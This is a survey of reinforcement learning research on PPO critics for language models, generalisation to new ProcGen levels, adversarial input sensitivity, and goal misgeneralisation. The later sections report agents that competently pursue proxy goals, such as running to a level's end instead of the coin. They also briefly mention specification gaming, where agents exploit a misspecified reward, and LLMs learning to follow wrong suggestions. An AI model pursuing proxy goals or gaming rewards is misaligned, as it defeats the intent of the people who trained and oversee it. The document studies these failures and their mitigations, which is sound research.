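Reinforcement learning can teach a policy to prefer better actions if it identifies which steps of an answer were good. PPO uses a critic to identify these steps, but critics for language models have done this poorly.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) examined a critic for a 7B model trained on maths problems. To measure the true value of a partial solution, they let the model complete it 256 times and counted the correct answers. They also sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did so barely more often than the 20% expected by chance.

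Explained variance, the usual measure of critic quality, did not reveal the failure. The critic explained 70–90% of the variance in returns, but it could do this largely by telling easy problems from hard ones, without ranking the steps within each problem.

A critic also doubled the memory needed for the 7B model, adding 112 GB. GRPO and a similar method, RLOO, avoid this by using a group average instead, but they give every token in an answer the same credit, whether it was part of a key insight or a mistake. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), recent reasoning and agent systems train without a value network.

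Kazemnejad and colleagues still assigned credit to each step, but they estimated each step's value from nine sampled continuations instead of a critic. Each training iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's, but the method reached PPO's best accuracy in one third to two thirds of the time PPO needed.

### Can a better critic help?

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that critics still separate good answers from bad ones but miss changes within an answer. They call this value flattening. When the only reward R comes at the end and γ and λ are both 1, PPO trains the critic towards R at every token. For an answer with T tokens, critic outputs v₁ to v_T and average output v̄, the loss splits into two parts:

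(1/T) · Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) · Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

The second part of the loss penalises any variation within the answer. With unlimited data, the true values would still minimise the total loss, so this penalty does harm only because training is limited. Neighbouring states also differ by only one token, so their updates are nearly identical and pull their values together.

Li and colleagues therefore trained the critic at only three or four widely spaced points in each answer. A 4B model trained this way averaged 45.6% accuracy on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 37.6% with PPO and 39.3% with GRPO. An 8B model averaged 50.5%, compared with 48.5% with PPO and 47.9% with GRPO. The 4B model's gain depended on the spacing, because three randomly placed points gave only 36.6%.

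Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, changed the critic's output instead. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is the probability of success, and each new token changes its odds by a fixed rule:

new odds = old odds × P(token | success) / P(token | failure)

For example, suppose the probability of success is 0.5 and the next token is three times as likely in successful answers as in failed ones. The odds of success then rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and the value rises to 0.75. Changes in log-odds add, so the critic outputs one change per token and sums them.

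A standard critic correctly predicted whether the value would rise or fall between two points in an answer 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. With the policy held fixed, the new critic was right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. This small gain in accuracy may not fully explain why the new critic raised the overall maths scores of the 4B and 8B models by 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO.

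These critics can help even when they estimate values poorly, because with γ = λ = 1 the advantage of a token is R − V(s), so an error in V(s) only adds noise. Using a critic as the reward is riskier. *Unlocking the Critic* describes an experiment in which a frozen critic supplied the only reward. The policy outperformed ordinary PPO at first but then lost that gain.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critic with a linear probe on the policy's activations. The probe predicts the average reward for a prompt from activations on the prompt and a sampled answer, and from the model's uncertainty about each token. Predicting an answer's baseline from that same answer would bias the update, so the method samples two answers and uses each to predict the baseline for the other. On seven maths benchmarks, a 4B model scored 50.1 with this method and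 49.3 with PPO and a full-size critic. Without the exchange between answers, the score fell to 40.7.

The probe lets training use the value information in the activations with little extra computation. But it gives one value per prompt, so, like GRPO, it cannot identify which steps of an answer were good.

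## How well do policies and value functions carry over to new levels?

New levels from the same generator are a mild test of generalization, because the rules, the goal and the goal's appearance stay the same and only details such as the layout change. Agents can still do much worse on these levels than on the ones they trained on.

### Memorising the training levels

Researchers long tested most agents in the same environments they had trained them in, which cannot separate skill from memory. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun to separate the two. They trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply, then tested them on new levels. With the IMPALA encoder and 100 training levels, an agent completed 99.4% of those levels but only 66.6% of new ones. The table shows the share of levels completed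 with larger training sets, in CoinRun and in random mazes where the agent sees only nearby cells:

| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new | Mazes, training | Mazes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

It took 64,000 levels to nearly close the gap in the mazes. In their later work on all 16 ProcGen games, Cobbe and colleagues needed as many as 10,000 levels to close it. Simpler environments need fewer levels. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 are enough in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds.

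An agent trained without varied levels can appear skilled after learning almost nothing that carries over to new levels. In one ProcGen experiment, Cobbe and colleagues had agents play easy levels in a fixed order, starting every episode from the first level and advancing after each success. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but their performance collapsed when the levels appeared in random order.

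Training on more levels can also improve performance on the training levels themselves. In a harder version of CoinRun, the average training return rose from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 15.2 with 409,600. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum in the distribution of levels. They suggest that with more levels, the agent is more likely to learn skills that carry over from one training level to another.

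Four standard remedies for overfitting helped agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels do better on new ones. They were penalising large weights, randomly switching off units, masking parts of the image and normalising activations. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than any of these remedies.

### How value learning can discourage generalisation

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) traces part of the problem to temporal-difference learning, which trains value estimates towards bootstrapped targets. The final values rise gradually along the corridor from the first section, but after one pass of value iteration, cell 4 had a value of 1 and every other cell had 0. To fit this jump, a network must learn to give neighbouring states very different outputs.

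One can split the error in a table of values into eigenvectors of the transition matrix, just like the values themselves. Those with an eigenvalue λ near 1 are the gradual patterns, while those with λ near −1 reverse at every step. After training for a time t under a fixed policy, the fraction of each pattern's error that remains is

e^(−(1 − γλ)t)

With γ = 0.9 and t = 2, 82% of the error remains for λ = 1, 14% for λ = 0 and 2% for λ = −1. Training on complete returns would leave 14% of the error in every pattern. Bootstrapping therefore learns the gradual patterns (λ near 1) last, although they usually make up most of the true value function.

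This order is unhelpful because neural networks generalise best when they can learn gradual patterns first. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network that fits rapidly varying targets early in training learns to stop an update in one state from changing its outputs in others, and that this effect persists. In a small demonstration, they trained networks on such targets before training them on a real value function, and the networks then interpolated poorly between the training states.

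Researchers introduced the update rank to measure this effect in larger agents. They update the network on one of n states, record how much its output changes in all n, and repeat this from the original weights for each state. The results form an n × n matrix, and the update rank is the number of independent patterns among its rows, ignoring negligible ones.

With three states, a lookup table gives the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so its rank is 3. A network in which every update raises all three values equally gives (1, 1, 1) three times, so its rank is 1. A high rank means that the network learns each state separately, while a low rank means that updates spread between states, though not necessarily correctly. The network with rank 1, for example, could never learn that one state is better than another.

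DQN agents on Atari games started with a low update rank. In games with frequent rewards, the rank rose significantly within about 5 million frames, and the networks began to behave more like lookup tables. In games where the agent received no reward, the rank stayed low, as the theory predicts.

Lyle and colleagues then trained PPO, whose actor and critic share an encoder, and DAAC, which has separate actor and critic networks, on ten levels of each ProcGen game. Early in training, DAAC's critic had the highest update rank in every game, and the actors had the lowest. In several games, including BigFish, Heist and Miner, the actor's rank was much lower early on when the critic did not train the actor's encoder. Later, some actors had a higher rank than the critic.

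This pattern fits the theory, but it has another possible explanation. Two similar screens can have different values but the same best action, as in the Ninja levels that Raileanu and Fergus compared, so a critic may need to distinguish them however it learns. The measurements also cover only states from the training levels, so they are not direct evidence of how updates affect states from new levels.

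A more direct test is distillation, in which a freshly initialised network learns to copy the finished policy without training on the early value targets. On new ProcGen levels, copies of PPO agents did clearly better than the originals in five games, including BigFish and Chaser, and the copies' generalisation gaps were generally no larger. However, a copy also learns from a fixed target, whereas the original learned while its policy and data kept changing. Lyle and colleagues attribute the improvement to both differences but did not separate their effects.

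### Why the best policy on every training level can fail on a new one

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a second problem, which better features would not solve. An agent can learn by trial and error exactly what works in each training level. In a new level, several rules may fit its experience, and it cannot observe which one holds. The task is then partially observed, even if the screen shows the full state. The paper calls this an epistemic partially observable MDP (POMDP), because the hidden part is what the agent has not learned.

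One of their examples is a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map, or it can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map correctly, so training favours the map. If it can read only 90% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would be better in new zoos, although this was never the best strategy in training.

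Randomness can help for the same reason. Suppose each level has two doors, and a symbol shows which one leads out. A wrong door costs 1 and returns the agent to the same spot, and the episode ends after 100 attempts. The agent has learned every symbol in the training levels. A new level has an unfamiliar symbol that, judging by the training levels, has an 80% probability of meaning "left". The expected number of mistakes is then:

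| Policy in the new level | If left is correct | If right is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Left with probability 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left with probability 2/3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Left first, then right | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

"Always left" is the best choice if the agent has only one attempt, but by far the worst with repeated attempts, because if left is wrong, the agent repeats the mistake until time runs out. The last policy is the best, but it requires the agent to remember its first attempt. Ghosh and colleagues show that without memory, the best policy in this kind of task chooses each option with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here √0.8 : √0.2 is 2 : 1, which gives the third row.

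On a new level, the agent should act decisively where it is sure of the rule and vary its choices where it is not. Training does not teach this policy, because choosing randomly in a familiar level only adds mistakes. Making the agent equally random everywhere is not enough either. Ghosh and colleagues proved that general methods of adding randomness, such as PPO's bonus for varied choices, can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy on new levels.

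In one experiment, a DQN agent had to keep guessing the label of a clothing image until it was right. On new images, it often repeated the same wrong guess. Two modified agents did just as well in training and better on new images. One guessed randomly after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order of confidence.

Their algorithm for harder games, LEEP, trains four PPO policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalizes each one for disagreeing with a combined policy. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If two policies both give "left" 0.9 and "right" 0.1, combining them gives the same probabilities. If one of them instead gives "left" 0.1 and "right" 0.9, both maxima are 0.9, and each action gets 0.5. The agent therefore acts more randomly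 where its training levels don't determine which action is best.

With 200 training levels, LEEP outperformed PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's return on new levels fell during training to below that of its initial random policy. LEEP avoided this. An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so LEEP's advantage over PPO did not come only from having several policies.

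### Are agents better than random play on new levels?

PPO's result on Maze shows why a generalisation gap needs a reference point. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared agents with random play on the same levels. The agents learned eight ProcGen games with PPO for 8 million steps on 200 levels, and Keshari tested them on 100 others. For each game, there were three runs with each of two encoders. The table gives the average return on new levels when the agent sampled its actions and when it took the most probable action:

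| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same networks scored five times as much as random play when their actions were sampled, but only about half as much as random play when they acted greedily. This held in all six runs. Greedy actions did better in FruitBot, so no simple correction converts one kind of score into the other. With sampled actions, scores were significantly above random play in five of the eight games, inconclusive in BigFish and BossFight, and indistinguishable from random play in Heist.

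Always choosing the most probable action can score worse than choosing at random. Keshari suggests this happens because the greedy agent commits to an arbitrary preference and repeats a failing sequence of moves, much like the agent that always takes the left door. Another possible explanation is that several of ProcGen's 15 actions often have the same effect, so a policy can split its preference for "left" among three equivalent actions and make another action the most probable. This is probably not enough to explain the result, because greedy returns in Miner and Heist stayed below random play even when Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing.

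However, unfamiliar levels are not the main cause. In Miner, the agents scored about 7.5 on their training levels with sampled actions, but only 1.2 with greedy ones (each score is the return on new levels plus the reported gap). An agent that has not finished learning can be unsure even in familiar levels. Keshari's results therefore show how much greedy choices can lower returns, but they do not test Ghosh and colleagues' explanation for failures on new levels.

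Heist shows most clearly how the gap alone can mislead. The agent earns 10 for completing a level and 0 otherwise:

| Policy in Heist | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| 8 million steps, greedy | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 8 million steps, sampled | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| 25 million steps, sampled | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

The greedy agent has the smallest gap between training and new levels of the three trained agents because it does badly on both. With sampled actions, longer training raised the share of training levels the agent completed from 44% to 69%, but its return on new levels was still no better than chance. Even random play has a small gap, so the two sets of levels may differ slightly in difficulty.

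The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so training time was not the only difference. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* that PPO can stop improving when it collects too little data between updates. Small batches may therefore have left some of Keshari's shorter runs with policies that spread probability unusually evenly across actions.

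A policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability across actions, did not reliably identify the weak agents. The maximum with 15 actions is 2.71. The Miner policies had a high entropy of 2.09, but about two thirds of it came from choosing among actions with identical effects. In Heist, entropy was 2.57, close to the maximum, and the agent performed at chance on new levels.

Published results may also depend on how agents choose actions from their policies. Keshari checked the code behind 12 earlier ProcGen projects and found that 11 of them test agents on new levels. All 11 sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents, but nine do not state this choice in the code that runs the test. Sampling is reasonable because it tests the policy that PPO trained. The audit does not show that any published result is wrong.

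Random play is also an easy baseline to beat. ProcGen's usual scoring scale sets zero at the return of a policy trained without seeing the screen. On that scale, the agents scored only −0.02 in Dodgeball and 0.14 in CoinRun, although both scores were significantly above random play. They averaged 0.19 across the eight games, so they were much weaker than agents with standard training. Heist may be hard for agents in general, because the original ProcGen agents also ended near the random baseline on new levels of its easy version.

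### Small changes to the input

A policy can also fail on a familiar level if its input changes slightly. Suppose the difference between two actions' Q-values is a weighted sum of the 28,224 numbers in DQN's input, with every weight equal to 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by 0.001 shifts the difference by 0.28 if every change pushes it the same way, but typically by only 0.0017 if the changes are in random directions. A chosen change can therefore reverse the agent's choice of action even if random noise of the same size does not, especially where the action gap is small.

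*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) presents a method for finding such directions for value-based agents. For each state, the method uses the gradient to find the small image change that most favours a different action over the original one. It then finds the single direction that best matches these changes across ten episodes. A score from 0 to 1 measures how well a direction found under altered conditions captures the sensitivity found under the original ones.

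| Game | Unaltered, second run | Brightness and contrast | Image compression | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

Changes that barely alter the game for a human viewer can thus change which pixels the policy is sensitive to. A defence built around the original weak points might miss the new ones. But the scores do not measure how much worse the agent plays. Part of the change may be harmless, because if an altered policy takes the game into different states, the important objects will appear in different places.

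The usual defence is adversarial training, which penalises the network if a small change to the input could make another action look better than the current choice. Korkmaz found that policies trained this way still had sensitive directions, but these were concentrated in different parts of the screen from those of ordinary policies. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the sensitivity of the adversarially trained policies also varied much more from one state to the next.

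The defence may make other failures worse. An earlier paper by Korkmaz, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), reports that adversarially trained policies were more fragile than ordinary ones to natural changes such as blur and rotation. Training a policy to withstand the worst small change within a fixed limit therefore does not guarantee that it will withstand other kinds of change.

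Some weaknesses seem to come from the environments that agents share. Korkmaz (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* that sensitive directions were correlated across Atari games, even though each game had its own policy. Distillation offers some protection, at least against random noise. In Lyle and colleagues' Atari experiments, the distilled networks kept the same action more often than the originals when noise altered the image.

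### What narrows the gap?

Some of the largest recent gains on ProcGen came from a simple change to the encoder. The IMPALA encoder divides the screen into an 8 × 8 grid and, in its double-width version, computes 64 features for each cell. The next layer connects all 4,096 features to 256 units, which takes about a million weights, or 73% of the network's total. Each weight applies to one feature in one cell, so what this layer learns about an enemy on the left does not carry over to an enemy on the right.

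Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, averaged each feature over the whole grid first, which leaves 64 numbers and about 16,000 weights. The agent can still locate objects, because earlier layers can encode relations such as "enemy to the right of the agent". Their largest network scored 17% higher on new levels than the standard encoder, with 35% fewer parameters.

The gains were largest in games where the view does not follow the agent. This supports the paper's explanation that averaging makes the network less sensitive to where things appear on the screen.

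Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) then varied the image size in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*. Across all 16 games, the standard encoder's best score on new levels was 0.527, at 80 × 80 pixels. With averaging, the best score was 0.674, at 112 × 112. The gap between training and new levels fell from about 0.3 at 48 × 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112 × 112. The 0.3 gap comes from images blurrier than usual, since ProcGen's normal resolution is 64 × 64. Even the best agents lost about a quarter of their training score on new levels.

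The improvement was greatest in games with small or distant objects, such as StarPilot, Dodgeball, Maze and Heist. Some apparent failures to generalise may therefore have occurred because the images were too blurred to show these objects clearly. On the training levels, agents scored about 0.9 at most of the resolutions tested, perhaps because they could memorise what a blurred shape stood for.

The reason averaging helps so much is less clear. Trumpp and colleagues found that the standard encoder also improved when they shrank its large layer in other ways, so the number of weights may matter as well as the insensitivity to position. In StarPilot, saliency maps for the policy covered a smaller share of the screen as resolution rose, while those for the value function stayed broad. Perhaps a policy depends on only a few nearby objects and a value on the whole scene, but maps from a single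 game are weak evidence for this. Training also took about 2.7 times as long with the larger images. Trumpp and colleagues used a shared encoder for the actor and critic, so their results don't show how much separate encoders or level-specific critics would help.

Distillation, which trains a new network to copy a trained policy, can improve an agent without changing how it learned. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, copied a policy into several new networks and averaged their outputs. They proved an upper limit on the loss in new environments, and this limit falls with more copies and more varied data from the training levels.

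The main example is a robot arm that must reach a goal from any angle after training at only four, spaced 90° apart. The limit depends on how far a new angle can be from the nearest training angle, which is at most 45° with four training angles and 22.5° with eight. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including extremely wide networks and exact symmetry. In experiments where these assumptions did not hold, an ensemble trained on varied data still generalised significantly better than the original agent, and it took a small fraction of the computation needed to train several agents from scratch.

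## Why do some agents pursue the wrong goal in a new environment?

In a new environment, an agent can lose its competence, like the agents that did no better than random play on new levels of Heist. It can also stay competent but pursue something other than what its training rewarded, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, contains the first demonstrations of this in deep reinforcement learning.

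Making an agent more capable helps when it fails through incompetence, but can make matters worse when it pursues the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with learned models of its environment's dynamics and of the reward. Improving the dynamics model makes the agent better at planning, but if the reward model is wrong, it plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

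Shah, Varma and colleagues point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that an agent can learn an undesired goal even when the reward function is correctly specified. An agent with this problem, called goal misgeneralisation, does well in training and badly in new situations. In specification gaming, by contrast, designers specify the wrong reward and the agent exploits it, so its reward stays high.

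### Why reward cannot separate goals that coincide

In the five-cell corridor from the first section, the reward is always in cell 5, so "go to the reward" and "go right" lead to the same action in every cell. The return is also the same, so the reward doesn't favor either rule during training. If the reward moves to cell 1 and the agent starts in cell 3, the agent earns 0.9 by following "go to the reward" and nothing by following "go right".

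The rule an agent learns depends on the network, the algorithm and chance. A proxy is a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when the proxy relies on simpler features than the intended goal, or when the agent achieves the proxy more often. To pursue a proxy in new levels, the agent must also have trained on levels varied enough to teach it robust skills. Otherwise, it tends to memorise sequences of actions and fail in new levels.

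Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe mathematically how training spreads properties that it does not reward. A trait is any property that one can score in a model's answers, such as agreement with the user. If ω is the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability, and s is the answer's trait score, the average trait level changes by

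ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a trait appears in 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, or 60% overall. If an update raises the share of correct answers to 60% and treats all correct answers alike, the trait rises to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%.

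Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that learned arithmetic with GRPO. Each question came with a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The equation closely matched how the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed during training.

If a coin is always at the right-hand end of a level, "reaches the coin" and "reaches the end" have the same score in every episode. They therefore have the same covariance with ω, and training strengthens both equally. The equation does not determine which of the two will guide the agent when the coin is somewhere else.

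### Coins, cheese, lines and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on modified ProcGen games, normally for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. This is ten times as many levels as Cobbe and colleagues needed to close the ordinary generalisation gap. The researchers then changed one feature of the game:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end, often missing the coin |
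| Maze, first version | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze, second version | Yellow line in a random place | Yellow gem and red line | Went to the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

In the keys and chests environment, only opening a chest earns a reward, and each chest uses up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect them all. In the test, half of the keys were useless, but the agent still fetched them, which delayed the reward. It occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

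The CoinRun agent still responded somewhat to the coin. Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would hit the coin by accident, using an invisible coin as a baseline. The trained agent missed the visible coin less often than in this baseline.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more random placement reduced it further. But in the first maze, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region around the corner. One possible reason is that going to the corner still brings the agent close to the cheese, whereas an agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level can miss the coin altogether.

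An agent can also acquire both goals. Mini and colleagues tested a maze agent that had trained with the cheese near the top right corner. In 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, it went to the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used the maze's layout predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. The agent was more likely to choose the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it.

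### Actor and critic with different proxies

The CoinRun agent's actor and critic shared an encoder but generalised differently. Langosco and colleagues compared the values the critic assigned to 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Attribution maps also highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

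The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an actor that pursued what the critic valued most would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The critic had apparently learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

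Training could not have corrected this mismatch, because every successful episode ended at the coin and no episode continued past the wall. The critic correctly assigned higher values to states closer to where the reward had always been. Training never put the actor in a situation where it should stop moving to the right.

So a value function is an unreliable guide to what a PPO agent will do in a new environment. Someone who looked only at the critic would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall. Langosco and colleagues add that the actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true values.

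### Colour, shape or chance?

The second maze seems to show that agents respond more to colour than to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They noticed that shrinking the image to the agent's 64 × 64 pixels hid the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They therefore redrew the objects and used simpler 5 × 5 mazes, but most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

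When a green line replaced the red one, however, many agents chose the line. The agent receives each image as red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that finds its goal through the red channel can detect the yellow gem but not the green line. An agent that uses the green channel can detect both objects, and the line has the familiar shape.

To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on black backgrounds and made them choose between a red and a green line. This choice explained 56% of the variation in how often they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Retraining an agent by the same procedure with a different seed can therefore change which goal it pursues in a new environment, even if it performs equally well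 in training.

### Can training history predict preferences?

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for patterns across many agents. They trained PPO agents to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape in random 8 × 8 mazes. Some agents had one training stage and others had a second stage with a different goal, for a total of 108 agents. Adding stages with a distractor object brought the total to 298.

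They then tested each agent in 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 episodes. Some of these objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on as a goal. To see whether the choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

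If one object's score is 2 higher than another's, the agent chooses the higher-scoring object 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly identified the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, not counting near-ties. Training did not require the agents to be this consistent.

The scores showed that preferences from the first stage of training often persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross.

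Brown and Young explain these effects with a model called latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. In its simplest form, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Each training stage raises the values of the goal's two features equally until the goal reaches a target value. With a target of 2 and every feature starting at 0, the model gives:

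| Training goals | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After the first stage of the third sequence, a red cross is already worth 1 because it is red. The second stage only has to add another 1, which it divides equally between "red" and "cross". The value of "diamond" does not change because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The agent would therefore prefer its old goal, worth 2.5, to its new one, worth 2.

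In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. Crosses had by far the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Shapes generally mattered more than colours, the opposite of the yellow gem result, so neither preference is a general rule for such agents.

The model used 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents, and predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases that were not near-ties. Its accuracy fell to 79.0% when the researchers considered only episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model, but holding out a quarter of the training sequences barely increased its error. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, its error on agents with two stages was about half that of uniform guessing.

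The first stage matters, because a version of the model that used only the last stage was right in just 77.3% of cases. But a version that ignored the order of the stages was right in 87.1%, so order adds little accuracy on average.

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents varied a lot with the random seed, so the model may be better at predicting what a training sequence tends to produce than what a particular agent will do. It also covers only one kind of network in one kind of maze.

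### Choosing training levels by regret

If a few levels in which the goals differ can prevent the failure, a training method could search for such levels and use them more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied this approach in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that perfectly pursues the proxy can lose return there.

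Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner has an average return of 0.99. If training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may stop at this policy. In a new environment where the cheese is never in the corner, the policy would earn almost nothing.

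The paper's first theorem generalises this example to any task with returns between 0 and 1. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels, and training may stop once the average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is at most ε, some policy meets this standard but pursues the proxy perfectly in the new environment. If distinguishing levels make up a share β of that environment, and pursuing the proxy can cause a loss of more than C in each of them, this policy's loss there is more than β × C. The theorem shows that the failure is possible, but not that a network will learn this policy.

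The proposed remedy trains the agent to minimise regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest. The policy that always goes to the corner has an average regret of only 0.01 on the original levels, but the adversary can raise it to 1 by choosing only levels where the cheese is elsewhere.

The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the best result against this adversary has an average regret of at most ε under any distribution of the same levels. If the agent can observe which level it is in, the best policy has no regret in any level, so a policy within ε of it has an average regret of at most ε whichever levels the adversary chooses. If the agent cannot observe everything, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee is weaker.

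An adversary that minimised the agent's return would be less useful, because it could choose levels that no agent can solve. In such levels, regret is zero and pursuing the right goal earns no more than pursuing the wrong one.

### How well do regret-based methods work?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three training methods, all with PPO:

- Domain randomisation, the standard method, draws levels from a fixed distribution.
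- Prioritised level replay draws from the same distribution but keeps a store of high-regret levels to train on again.
- ACCEL also makes random edits to stored levels and keeps the results with the highest regret.

The tests of these methods used three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from zero to 10%, with 100% for comparison.

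To avoid the failure with domain randomisation, about 10% of levels had to be distinguishing levels in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly with 1% distinguishing levels, and some did so with fewer. As the theory predicts, their adversaries usually selected distinguishing levels far more often than they appeared in the original distribution.

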